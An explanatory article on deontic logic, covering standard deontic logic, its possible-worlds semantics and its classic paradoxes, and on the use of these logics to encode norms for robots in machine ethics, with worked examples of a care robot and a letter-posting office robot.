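# Deontic logic and the formal representation of obligations in machine ethics

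## What deontic logic is and why it is applied to machines

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies what follows from statements about obligation, permission and prohibition. The name comes from the Greek *déon*, which Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, translate as "what is binding" or "proper". Philosophers built the first symbolic systems in the twentieth century. Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines take ethical considerations into account when they act, and since the 2000s they have used deontic systems to write down norms for robots and software agents.

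People draw deontic inferences all the time. If you have borrowed a friend's car and ought to return it by noon, then you may not keep it past noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), which gives this example, adds that buying the friend dinner would be beyond the call of duty, so someone who does only the least they can do will not buy it. Deontic logic connects statements about what you ought to do with statements about what you may do. Ordinary logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", treats "you ought to return the car" as a single block with no connection to "you may not keep it", so it cannot deliver even the first of these inferences.

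### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Let p be any sentence, such as "you return the car by noon". O p then means that it is obligatory that p, P p that it is permitted that p, and F p that it is forbidden that p. One of the three is enough to define the others:

- F p is the same as O not-p. To forbid smoking is to oblige people not to smoke.
- P p is the same as not-O not-p. Smoking is permitted if there is no obligation not to smoke.

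The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started from permission rather than obligation. If theft is not permitted, it is forbidden, and if disobeying the law is forbidden, obeying it is obligatory. The two approaches are equivalent as long as logically equivalent sentences can replace each other after O, so that O p and O not-not-p are equivalent.

Under these definitions, everything is obligatory (O p), forbidden (O not-p), or optional, meaning neither. Permission covers both the obligatory and the optional, so "you may" does not imply "you may also refrain". *Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1956), a reprint of the 1951 paper that founded the modern subject, uses smoking in a smoking compartment as its example of an optional act. Von Wright called such acts morally indifferent, which is a poor label because the dinner for the friend is optional but hardly a matter of indifference.

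Every p falls into at least one of the three classes as a matter of plain logic, but the claim that no p falls into two of them requires the assumption that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Von Wright considered dropping this assumption. If an act and its omission were both forbidden, the agent would break a rule whatever they did. He did not think this alone showed the situation to be illogical, and in the end he appealed to ordinary language, in which he thought we would refuse to call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. People who speak of conflicting duties seem to use the words differently, so the assumption is less secure than the rest of the scheme.

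Permission also combines differently from truth. If two sentences are true, so is their conjunction. But I may be free to promise you a gift, and free not to give it, and still be forbidden to promise it and then not give it. "Or" does work the same way for permission as for truth, at least on von Wright's reading, so "speaking loudly or smoking" is permitted in the reading room exactly when at least one of the two is permitted. He used this fact to build a mechanical test for deontic arguments. Suppose you ought to return the car, and returning it commits you to driving across town, which von Wright wrote as an obligation that if you return it, you drive. There are four combinations: returning and driving, returning without driving, driving without returning, and neither. The first premise rules out both combinations in which you do not return the car. The second rules out returning without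 driving. Together they rule out every combination in which you do not drive, so not driving is not permitted, and you ought to drive.

One of the test's less obvious results is that, if promises bind, promising to do something forbidden is itself forbidden. Von Wright remarked that it is unclear whether some of his laws are truths of logic or of a particular moral code. This uncertainty matters when designers build the logic into a machine, because their choice of logic may bring in moral commitments that nobody chose.

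### Why obligation is not a kind of necessity

The definitions above have an exact counterpart in the logic of necessity and possibility. "Possible" means "not necessarily false", just as "permitted" means "not obligatory to omit". This parallel has shaped the whole subject. The most common account of O p, that p is true in every acceptable world, comes directly from the standard account of necessity.

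The analogy between obligation and necessity, and between permission and possibility, fails at one point. Whatever is necessary is true, and whatever is true is possible, but an obligatory act may not be performed, and an act that is performed may be forbidden. For example, a person can keep a car past the time they were obliged to return it. Von Wright concluded that the performance of an act does not determine whether it was obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A logic of norms therefore has to describe both how things are and how they ought to be, and still give sensible answers when the two differ.

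The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926, and it failed on this point. Mally read "if p then q" in the thin sense common in logic, on which it is true whenever p is false or q is true. He assumed that some u is unconditionally obligatory, that not-u is not obligatory, and that whatever follows, in this thin sense, from something obligatory is also obligatory. Now take any true sentence p. "If u then p" is true because p is true, so p is obligatory. Next, take any obligatory p and suppose it is false. "If p then not-u" is then true because p is false, so not-u is obligatory, which contradicts the second assumption. Hence O p holds exactly when p does. Karl Menger, who first pointed this out, observed that one could insert or delete the "ought" sign anywhere in Mally's formulas without changing anything. Mally had noticed some of the odd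 consequences himself. He kept the axioms and reinterpreted the system as a theory of correct willing. This reading had some basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* explains that he had all along read his "ought" sign also as "I want it to be the case that".

### Rules that regulate and rules that define

Obligations, permissions and prohibitions are regulative norms, which govern conduct that could exist without them. Table manners, for example, regulate eating, which people did before there were table manners. The philosopher John Searle contrasted regulative norms with constitutive norms, which create the thing they are about, as the rules of chess create chess. He gave constitutive norms the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as a five-euro bill.

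A lawmaker could in principle do without constitutive norms, which define legal categories such as property. Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, compare two ways of protecting a field. The first system forbids people to enter fenced fields. The second defines a fenced field as property and forbids trespass on property. The same acts are violations in both systems, but the systems differ in how they handle changes in the law. If fields by the river are to stay open, the first system needs a special permission that overrides its prohibition. The second can keep its prohibition unchanged and needs only a new definition, under which a riverside field does not count as property even if it is fenced. However, the second system requires more rules.

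Designers of artificial agents have adopted this distinction between regulative and constitutive norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a March 2026 thesis on learning agents that follow norms, uses both kinds and writes the regulative ones with O, P and F. The constitutive norms are often the harder part for a machine. For example, a robot that must respect privacy needs to know which rooms count as private and what counts as an invitation.

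### From medieval philosophy to machine ethics

Writers in the Islamic world were comparing duty with necessity by the tenth century. Abd al-Jabbar (935–1025) called an act obligatory if the person who omits it deserves blame, and evil if the person who does it deserves blame. Fourteenth-century European philosophers used the equivalences between O, P and F given above, as Hilpinen and McNamara recount, and some already doubted that every law of necessity applied to duty. Leibniz later described the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do, and the obligatory as what is necessary. After Mally's failed attempt, von Wright's 1951 paper turned these analogies into a working symbolic logic, and later work built on it.

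Computer scientists began using deontic logic to govern machines in the 2000s. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) dates the start of machine ethics in computer science to a symposium in 2005. The host, AAAI (2005), the main American association for AI research, collected the symposium's papers, including one on ethical robots "via mechanized deontic logic". Another, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), proposed that a machine could apply a version of Kant's ethics by testing the rule behind each prospective action for consistency, then using the result to classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory.

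Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) stated the hope more fully a year later in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*. They proposed that robots should perform a meaningful action only if it can be proved permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. People first choose an ethical code in English. Engineers then write it as formulas, along with formulas that describe time, action and the robot's surroundings, including details such as a hospital's floor plan. If the automated reasoner cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends its behaviour and human overseers work out the answer.

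This approach is supposed to have several advantages. The norms are separate from the rest of the program, so people can read, dispute and replace them. Bringsjord and colleagues took no side between ethical theories, and imagined a hospital that used utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and duty-based rules for mercy killing. The proof also explains what the robot did. For that reason, Bringsjord and colleagues wanted proofs in the style of natural deduction, which resembles human argument in making a supposition and working out what follows. They rejected resolution, a method common in theorem provers, because few people can follow its output. The same formulas can also be used while the robot is running, in a component (later called an ethical governor) that checks each proposed action against stored norms.

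Their main argument was about trust. A robot can pass many tests and still fail in the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises. This is a real advantage, but a proof guarantees its conclusion only if the premises are true. In their own hospital example, one premise is that the robots do carry out their most stringent obligations.

Another of their arguments is now out of date. In 2006 they wrote that machines could not work directly with natural language and would not be able to for the foreseeable future, so any rules for a robot had to be formal. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for the social intelligence of household robots, includes house rules in ordinary English and grades what the robot does with them. The case for logic now has to be that people can inspect formal rules and prove things about them.

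Researchers continue to make that case. The Third International Workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, or FEAR (2026), took place in Manchester on 3 November 2026, and its topics included logics for morality and the verification of ethical reasoning. The community is small. According to Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, the programme chair, Louise Dennis, recalled only about five people at the first meeting. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026), published that October, still describes deontic logics as the principal tool for formalizing norms. It combines one with a logic of belief, because whether a norm applies can depend on what an agent believes.

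### A care robot and four norms

Most of the difficulties in the subject show up in a very small set of rules. Imagine a robot that looks after a patient at home, under these norms:

1. The robot ought not to enter the bedroom uninvited.
2. If it stays out, it ought not to announce itself.
3. If it enters uninvited, it ought to announce itself.
4. If the patient has fallen, it ought to enter.

The robot is invented, but its duties resemble ones that researchers now work with. One *LUDIUS* rule is to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. If a robot sent to ask someone about dinner is told not to come in, it should ask from the doorway. The fourth norm has a parallel in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026), which discusses a care robot with a camera that can tell whether a vulnerable user has fallen. The camera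 raises a privacy question, while the duty of care means that a robot able to recognize that a patient is unwell should also be able to get help.

On a quiet night, the robot meets every norm that applies by staying out and keeping silent. Norm 1 has the form F p, where p stands for "the robot enters uninvited". The other three norms are conditional, and how to write their "if" in symbols is disputed.

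Suppose the robot goes in uninvited although nothing is wrong. It has violated norm 1, and norm 3 now requires it to announce itself, because entering openly is better than entering by stealth. Obligations like this, which come into force when another has been violated, are called contrary-to-duty obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues conceded that their method did not yet provide for them. They thought it would have to, because even if robots never failed in their duties, the humans working beside them would.

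Suppose instead that the patient has fallen and cannot call out. Norm 4 requires the robot to enter, but norm 1 forbids it to enter without an invitation, which nobody can give. The same act is then both obligatory and forbidden, which von Wright's scheme excludes. A nurse who read the same list would go in at once, judging that the fall matters more than the missing invitation. The list doesn't include that ranking, so someone has to write it down for the robot.

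## Standard deontic logic and its possible-worlds semantics

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the field's benchmark system. It grew out of von Wright's 1951 logic but made an important change to what the letters stand for. Von Wright's letters stood for kinds of act, such as smoking. Because "smoking" is not a sentence, he could not write that smoking is forbidden and someone is smoking anyway. In SDL the letters stand for sentences, so a violation can be written as O p together with not-p.

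### The axioms and what follows from them

Let p → q stand for the thin "if p then q" that Mally used. A theorem is any formula that the axioms and rules prove. SDL has three kinds of axiom and two rules:

- Tautologies: every truth of ordinary logic, such as "p or not-p", is an axiom.
- K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p happens only along with q, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
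- No conflict: O p → not-O not-p. If p is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- Modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is O p.

Most everyday inferences in standard deontic logic use axiom K. Suppose it ought to be that if the care robot stays out of the bedroom, it keeps silent, and suppose it ought to stay out. Then, by K, it ought to keep silent. The necessitation rule applies only to theorems, so the mere fact that the robot is in the bedroom does not imply that it ought to be there.

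Logicians also call the system KD, where D is the no-conflict axiom. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), which describes a course taught with proof software, derives SDL by reading the symbol for "necessarily" as "it ought to be that".

Closure under consequence, the principle behind much of the trouble with SDL, takes two lines to derive:

1. Suppose p → q is a theorem. By necessitation, O(p → q) is a theorem.
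2. By K and modus ponens, O p → O q is a theorem.

In standard deontic logic, whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. If a robot ought to stay out and keep silent, it ought to stay out. But the same rule implies that if the robot ought to stay out, it ought to either stay out or set fire to the curtains, which is a version of Ross's paradox.

Standard deontic logic also implies aggregation, the principle that if p and q are each obligatory, so is "p and q". The formula p → (q → (p and q)) is a tautology, so closure gives O p → O(q → (p and q)), and aggregation follows by K. The principle causes problems when two duties conflict.

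### Acceptable worlds

To explain what O means, logicians use the possible worlds that Saul Kripke had used to interpret necessity. A model has a set of worlds, each a complete way things could be, and a list of which sentences are true in each. It also has a relation of acceptability between worlds. World j is acceptable from world i if everything obligatory at i is true in j. Acceptability is relative because obligations vary: in a world where you never borrowed the car, you have no duty to return it. The three operators then work as follows:

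- O p is true at i if p is true in every world acceptable from i.
- P p is true at i if p is true in at least one of them.
- F p is true at i if p is true in none of them.

Each world must have at least one world acceptable from it, a condition called seriality. If some world had none, "every acceptable world makes p true" would hold there for any p, because there would be no acceptable world where p is false. Everything would then be obligatory at that world, including both p and not-p, and nothing would be permitted.

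Seriality makes the no-conflict axiom hold. If O p is true at i, then p is true in every world acceptable from i, and by seriality at least one such world, j, exists. If O not-p were also true at i, not-p would be true in j too, which is impossible. So O not-p is false at i.

The other axioms also hold in all such models, so a formula that fails in even one of them is unprovable. Conversely, any formula true at every world of every such model is a theorem.

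An example is O(O p → p), which means roughly that obligations ought to be fulfilled. SDL does not prove this formula, although it seems like something a logic of duty should include. A
 countermodel has three worlds. Only the second is acceptable from the first, and only the third is acceptable from the second and from itself. If p is true in the third world and false in the second, then p is obligatory but false in the second. Since the second world is the only one acceptable from the first, O(O p → p) is false in the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition that would make the formula valid, which is that every acceptable world must be acceptable from itself.

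### A model for the care robot

Take the robot on a quiet night, when nobody has fallen. It ought not to enter uninvited, and if it stays out it ought not to announce itself. Its norms do not mention recharging its battery. Four worlds are enough, with the same ones acceptable from all four:

| World | Enters uninvited | Announces itself | Recharges | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | no | yes | yes |
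| w2 | no | no | no | yes |
| w3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| w4 | yes | no | no | no |

The robot enters in neither w1 nor w2, so entering is forbidden and staying out is obligatory. It announces itself in neither, so announcing is forbidden too. It recharges in w1 but not in w2, so both recharging and not recharging are permitted.

Suppose w4 is the actual world, so the robot has crept in. Entering is still forbidden at w4 because the acceptable worlds are still w1 and w2. The model can represent this violation without contradiction, which Mally's system could not do.

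However, the model gets the robot's next duty wrong. The third norm requires a robot that has entered uninvited to announce itself, but the model forbids announcing at w4. Making w3 the only world acceptable from w4 would make announcing obligatory, but it would also make entering obligatory, because the robot enters in w3. The robot would then have a duty to break the rule because it had already broken it. Chisholm's puzzle, the best-known problem about contrary-to-duty obligations, arises from this difficulty.

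### Best worlds

The table sorts worlds into two groups, although w3 is plainly better than w4. The semantics can instead use a ranking of worlds. Each world is at least as good as itself, any two worlds can be compared, and if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. O p is then true if p is true in all the best worlds. If w1 and w2 are tied at the top, followed by w3 and then w4, the robot has the same obligations as before, because SDL uses only the top rank. Logics of conditional obligation also use the lower ranks.

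AI researchers have used both versions. Some ranked situations by how ideal they are in order to add SDL's obligations to the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) instead uses the plain possible-worlds account, without the ranking.

The ranked version assumes that there are best worlds, which logicians call the limit assumption. Paul McNamara's survey *Deontic Logic* reports a counterexample by Blake Barley. A dial can be set anywhere from 0 to 1. Both ends bring disaster, but in between, the higher the number, the better the result. For any setting below 1 there is a better one, so no setting is best. The philosopher David Lewis argued that logic should not rule out such cases. One can avoid the assumption by counting p as obligatory if it is true in every world from some point in the ranking upwards. But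 then, for every number below 1, you ought to turn the dial past it, and you can meet all these duties together only by turning it to 1, which is forbidden.

"Best" is also ambiguous if some worlds are not comparable. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) distinguishes maximal worlds, for which no other world is better, from optimal worlds, which are at least as good as every other. If there are only two worlds and neither is at least as good as the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. The distinction makes no difference in SDL, because its ranking makes any two worlds comparable.

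### Obligation defined by necessity

In the 1950s Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a way to do without O as a basic notion. In Kanger's version, one adds to the logic of necessity a constant d, for "all normative demands are met", and an axiom that d is possible. The deontic operators are then abbreviations:

- O p means "necessarily, if d then p".
- P p means "possibly, both d and p".
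- F p means "necessarily, if p then not-d".

The no-conflict axiom becomes a theorem. If meeting all demands necessitated both p and not-p, it would necessitate a contradiction, and d would be impossible. The rest of SDL also follows. Anderson used a sanction in place of d. Smiley's *Relative necessity* summarizes Anderson's definition, under which an action is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does.

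The reduction matches SDL exactly only if the logic of necessity is very weak. Most people would add that whatever is necessary is true, and this makes O(O p → p) provable. The reduction also implies that whatever is obligatory is possible, which is awkward because a debtor who has gambled away the ten dollars they owe still seems obligated to repay it. Determinism raises a more serious problem. If every truth is necessary, then d necessitates any true p, so p is obligatory. And if some p were obligatory but false, not-p would be necessary and therefore obligatory too, which the no-conflict theorem excludes. So O p holds exactly when p does, as in Mally's system.

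The usual objection to the reduction as an explanation of obligation is that it is circular, since "all normative demands are met" seems to mean that all obligations have been fulfilled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers reading d as "circumstances are ideal", but ideal circumstances might include kindnesses that nobody owed. Anderson's penalty looks more promising, unless being liable to punishment means that others are permitted to punish you. The question of what such a constant means was still open in 2006, when *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst 2006) returned to it for a range of systems, with a constant glossed as "the good thing". The question does not matter for a program that only needs to prove theorems, because the proofs are valid whatever d means.

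### Assumptions built into SDL

On the night the patient falls, the robot ought to enter and ought not to enter. No world meets both norms, so none is acceptable, and seriality excludes the case because it requires at least one acceptable world. Deleting the no-conflict axiom is not enough to allow the conflict, because aggregation would still combine the two duties into a duty to enter and not enter. Since everything follows from a contradiction, closure would then make everything obligatory. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* builds on a weaker logic by Brian Chellas that keeps closure but gives up aggregation, and therefore tolerates conflicts. Philosophers disagree about whether any such conflict is a real dilemma.

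SDL also treats everything as obligatory, forbidden or optional, so anything the norms do not cover is permitted. The robot may therefore recharge even though nobody gave it permission. SDL has no category for undecided matters, yet one might have said that whether a website could store people's searches was undecided before there was any law on it.

Necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, including that it is raining or not raining. "Nothing is obligatory" is therefore a contradiction, even as a description of the universe before anyone existed. Von Wright rejected the rule. Føllesdal and Hilpinen thought it harmless because nobody can fail in such a duty, but McNamara replies that it is just as doubtful that anyone can bring a tautology about. Giving up necessitation while keeping closure under logical consequence does not help much, because a tautology follows from anything, so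 a single obligation makes all tautologies obligatory again.

### "Ought", "must" and going beyond duty

SDL has only one grade of obligation, so it cannot consistently represent sensible advice such as "you can skip the meeting, but you ought to attend". If p stands for "you attend", the advice becomes P not-p together with O p. But P not-p is equivalent to not-O p, so the formalized advice is a contradiction.

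McNamara's *Must I Do What I Ought?* concludes that the opposite of "you can skip it" is "you must do it", and that "ought" is weaker. In his example, two people are driving to work and can usually take either of two exits. The passenger knows that a bridge on the second route is closed and says "you ought to turn here" at the first exit. This is true but misleading, because it suggests that the other exit would also be acceptable. The passenger should have said "must". Vander Klok and Hohaus quote a similar example from Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, in which employees must wash their hands and non-employees really ought to. According to *A square of necessities*, many languages express the weaker notion by adding a marking to their word for "must", so the difference is not unique to English.

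One could reply that "ought" is ambiguous and sometimes means "must", as in "you ought to keep your promises". McNamara answers that promises happen to be things we must keep, and that we should not add a second meaning to "ought". I find that plausible, but SDL has a problem either way, since it cannot express the weaker sense alongside the stronger one.

His own remedy is to rank the acceptable worlds. You must do something if you do it in every acceptable world, and you ought to do it if you do it in every acceptable world at or above some rank. "Must" then implies "ought", but not the other way round. Each word on its own satisfies all the principles of SDL, which may be why logicians so easily confused them.

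The same ranking can also represent supererogation, or going beyond the call of duty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts*, you are obliged to contact someone on business by emailing, phoning or visiting. Each of the three is optional, but more personal contact is better. Emailing is the least you can do, visiting is what you ought to do, and both phoning and visiting go beyond the call of duty.

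SDL can express the duty to make contact and the fact that each way of doing so is optional, but nothing more. If the ranking were reversed, so that an email was best and a visit was the least you could do, the same worlds would be acceptable and the same SDL formulas would be true. But emailing would now go beyond the call of duty, and visiting would not. Therefore no SDL formula can mean "this goes beyond the call of duty", and by the same argument none can mean "ought" in the weaker sense.

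Counting only the best worlds as acceptable worsens the problem, because visiting then becomes a duty and emailing a violation. McNamara objects for this reason to the common practice of calling the acceptable worlds "ideal". McNamara's *Supererogation, Inside and Out* describes a mailwoman who enters a burning building, at great risk, to save a toddler. If obligation meant truth in all the ideal worlds, and she rescued the toddler in all of them, the rescue would be no more than her duty, and a passer-by who waited for the fire engines would have violated an obligation.

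## Paradoxes about what follows from an obligation or a permission

Every sentence has infinitely many logical consequences, so closure under consequence turns one obligation into infinitely many. Most of the extra obligations are harmless, but a few look so wrong that philosophers have used them to argue against SDL, and sometimes against deontic logic as a whole.

### Posting the letter or burning it

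Alf Ross published the best-known case in 1941. Let m stand for "you post the letter" and b for "you burn it".

1. You ought to post the letter: O m.
2. m → (m or b) is a truth of ordinary logic.
3. By closure, O(m or b): you ought to post the letter or burn it.

Ross was writing about commands, and Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* suggests that the puzzle is perhaps worst for them. If "Post the letter!" implies "Post the letter or burn it!", then someone who burns the letter has obeyed the second command. Any act, however bad, obeys infinitely many commands derived in this way, so such commands are a poor guide to conduct.

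### Helping a victim and knowing about a crime

Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) uses "and" instead of "or". Let h stand for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "someone has robbed Smith".

1. Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed: O(h and r).
2. (h and r) → r is a truth of ordinary logic.
3. By closure, O r: it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith.

Robbery is also forbidden, so SDL now contains a contradiction. The puzzle can arise with only one person, because a robber who ought to repent of a robbery can do so only if it took place. *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues) traces such examples back to the Middle Ages. Stephen Langton (1150–1228) observed that a man who wills to visit his sick father does not thereby will his father to be sick.

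Lennart Åqvist's paradox of epistemic obligation (1967) concerns knowledge. Let r now stand for "someone is robbing the bank" and K r for "the guard knows that r".

1. During a robbery, the guard ought to know about it: O K r.
2. Nobody can know something false, so K r → r is a law of the logic of knowledge.
3. By closure, O r: someone ought to be robbing the bank.

The paradox also arises when the known fact is not a crime. If a reformed bank robber walks into a bank as a customer, the guard ought to know that he is there, but the customer had no obligation to come.

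### Tea or coffee

With permission, SDL proves too little. "You may have tea or coffee" normally tells you that you may have tea and that you may have coffee. But in SDL, as in von Wright's example of speaking loudly or smoking, P(t or c) requires only that one of the two be permitted, so it can be true when tea is forbidden. The obvious remedy is to add a free choice principle, P(p or q) → (P p and P q). The result is a disaster:

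1. p → (p or q) is a truth of ordinary logic.
2. Closure for obligation carries over to permission, so P p → P(p or q).
3. By free choice, P(p or q) → P q.
4. Therefore P p → P q, for any p and q whatever.

With free choice added to SDL, everything is permitted if anything is. If you may order soup, for example, you may also leave without paying, so you have no obligation to pay. The same reasoning removes every other obligation, but SDL makes tautologies obligatory, so the resulting logic is inconsistent. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, show that the four steps go through in any logic where whatever follows from something permitted is also permitted.

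### Weak and strong permission

The trouble arises partly because "permitted" has two meanings. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm grants it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) gives the example of a code that lets you choose whether to keep a cat and has no rule about bobcats. Keeping a cat is strongly permitted, while keeping a bobcat is only weakly permitted. SDL's P p does not distinguish the two kinds of permission.

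According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), an explicit permission can make an exception to an existing prohibition or block a future one, which the mere absence of a prohibition cannot do. In one of the paper's examples, drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it. A programmer who can express only obligations might represent the sign as an obligation to make a U-turn. If this obligation outranks the ban, the program concludes that drivers must make one. If the programmer has not ranked the two rules, the program concludes neither that drivers must make a U-turn nor that they must not, so the U-turn is only weakly permitted.

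The distinction matters for the robots that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, which act only if they can prove an action permissible. If "permissible" means strongly permitted, someone has to explicitly permit everything the care robot does, including recharging its battery. If it means weakly permitted, the robot may do anything its designers did not think to forbid.

Free choice is more plausible for strong permission. A host who grants you tea has not granted you "tea or the silver spoons", so step 2 of the derivation looks wrong. But the principle still needs a restriction. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, etiquette allows dinner guests to eat or to talk, but not to talk while eating. Unrestricted free choice gives a guest permission to talk, so as soon as the guest starts eating, talking is both permitted and forbidden. Governatori and Rotolo therefore derive a permission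 for each option only if that option is not forbidden. This restriction is no use in SDL, where "not forbidden" means "permitted", so the restricted principle becomes a tautology.

### Are the conclusions true but odd to say?

Many logicians accept Ross's conclusion and explain why it sounds wrong. If John has grey hair, it is true that he has grey or black hair, but someone who knows his hair is grey would mislead you by saying only that. Abrahams and Kimbrough (2002), in *Treating Disjunctive Obligation and Conjunctive Action in Event Semantics with Disquotation*, use this comparison to explain the reply, though they also offer an alternative. Hansen adds that Ross's conclusion is harmless if O p means, as Kanger reads it, that p is necessary for meeting every demand. You cannot meet every demand without posting the letter, so you cannot meet every demand without posting it or burning it.

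Lindström's *Ross’ och Priors paradoxer* defends a reply of this kind and quotes an objection by Sven Danielsson. Suppose you ought to post the letter. Then both "you ought to post it or give warning that you won't" and "you ought to post it or burn it" are true. If neither warning nor burning is allowed, the reply implies only that you should not say either sentence. Danielsson thought it easy to imagine situations in which this is not very reasonable.

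Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen similarly suggested, for free choice, that someone who means to permit each drink can write P t and P c. This works, but whoever translates the English sentence has to determine which meaning the speaker intended.

The reply that the conclusion is true but impolite to say works much less well for the Good Samaritan, because "Someone ought to have robbed Smith" contradicts the ban on robbery. Defenders of closure such as Hector-Neri Castañeda therefore argue that the premise is a conditional, r → O h, which says that if someone has robbed Smith, Jones ought to help him. Since r is true, O h follows, but O r does not, because Jones could help Smith without any robbery. The same rewriting fails for the bank guard. From r → O K r and the fact that a robbery is under way, O K r follows, and closure gives O r again, because the guard can know of a robbery only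 if there is one.

### Giving up closure

Without closure, the derivations about the letter, the victim and the guard all stop at step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes neighbourhood semantics for logics without closure, which gives each world a list of obligatory propositions instead of a set of acceptable worlds. O p is true at a world if p is on that world's list, and the list can include p without including everything that follows from p.

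Frank Jackson and Lou Goble give a more principled reason to reject closure. On their view, roughly, p ought to be the case if things would be better with p than without it. Given the robbery, things would be worse if Jones did not help the victim, so he ought to help. But things would be better without the robbery, so there ought not to have been one. The same comparison gives the right answers about the guard.

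Dropping closure also blocks ordinary inferences. In *Alf Ross igen*, Danielsson (2008) remarks that little is left of von Wright's 1951 logic without it. If stealing is forbidden, stealing while being a reader of Proust ought to be forbidden too, but Hansen notes that this inference also depends on closure. Without closure, a care robot might be able to prove that it must not enter uninvited, but not that it must not enter uninvited and singing. Even the prohibition on burning the letter can depend on closure, which lets us derive a duty not to burn the letter from the duty to post it if posting it rules out burning it.

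Danielsson therefore tried to keep closure for ordinary cases. He allowed the step from O(p and q) to O p only if q could be true without p and could also be false without p. This blocks the usual proof of Ross's conclusion, which rewrites m as "(m or b) and m" and then drops the second half. The second half cannot be true without the first, so the restriction forbids the step. But Hansen found a way around it by adding an unrelated duty to write the letter, w:

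1. O m and O w give O(m and w).
2. m is equivalent to "(m or b) and (m or not-b)", so O((m or b) and ((m or not-b) and w)).
3. You could write the letter and then neither post nor burn it. You could also do none of the three. So the second half, "(m or not-b) and w", can be true or false without "m or b".
4. The restriction therefore allows the step to O(m or b).

I think this is a serious problem for the restriction, because hardly anyone has only one duty.

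Dropping closure is also not enough to save unrestricted free choice. "You order soup" is logically equivalent to "you order soup and pay, or you order soup and don't pay." If logically equivalent sentences can replace each other after P, free choice lets us infer permission to order soup and not pay from permission to order soup. Governatori and Rotolo's restriction blocks this inference if not paying is forbidden. Kit Fine gives up the replacement of equivalents altogether. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fine interprets "Sing or dance!" through the actions that exactly comply with it, and logically equivalent sentences can differ in which actions exactly comply with them.

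### Obligations to act

Another reply is that obligations apply to actions, not to propositions. In 1988 John-Jules Meyer adapted Anderson's reduction to actions, so that an action is obligatory if not doing it always leads to a violation. Under a related definition, an action is strongly permitted if every way of doing it ends acceptably.

This definition handles the tea and coffee case. If every way of having tea or coffee ends acceptably, then so does every way of having tea and every way of having coffee. But permission to have tea does not imply permission to have tea or steal the spoons, so permitting one act does not end up permitting every act. However, the definition is very demanding. You could have tea and throw the cup at your host, so tea is not strongly permitted unless that is acceptable too.

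The Good Samaritan paradox is also easier to resolve, because Jones's duty applies to helping, and the earlier robbery is not one of Jones's actions. But knowing is not an action, so one would have to replace the guard's duty to know with a duty to find out or to keep watch. Ross's paradox remains. If not posting the letter always leads to a violation, then so does neither posting nor burning it, since that is one way of not posting it. "Post or burn" is therefore obligatory under Meyer's definition.

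### Goals and violations in a machine

Whether Ross's conclusion is dangerous in a machine depends on how the program uses it. An office robot might have a single norm, O m (the letter must be posted), and a theorem prover that uses closure to add the obligations "post or burn" and "post, burn or shred". The robot's planner, which chooses actions to reach goals, treats all three obligations as goals of equal weight.

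| What the robot does | "Post" | "Post or burn" | "Post, burn or shred" | Goals met | Violates O m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the letter | met | met | met | 3 of 3 | no |
| Burns the letter | not met | met | met | 2 of 3 | yes |
| Leaves it on the desk | not met | not met | not met | 0 of 3 | yes |

If the post office is far away and the planner weighs goals against effort, it may settle for burning the letter. It would even prefer burning the letter to leaving it on the desk, where someone else could still post it. A planner that insisted on meeting every goal would post the letter, but if it treated "post or burn" as a separate goal and found the post office closed, it might burn the letter instead.

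That last step needs an extra principle. Persson's *Alf Ross' paradox* gives Danielsson's two starting principles: closure, and the rule that if you ought to do a or b and do not do a, you ought to do b. SDL does not contain the second. Even if you fail to post the letter, you post it in every acceptable world, so SDL gives you no duty to burn it. Persson's *Svar till Danielsson om Alf Ross' paradox* (2009) argues that the step to burning needs a stronger reading of "you ought to post or burn", on which you ought to choose one of the two over everything else but neither over the other. A planner that treats the options as interchangeable uses this reading, which does not follow from O m.

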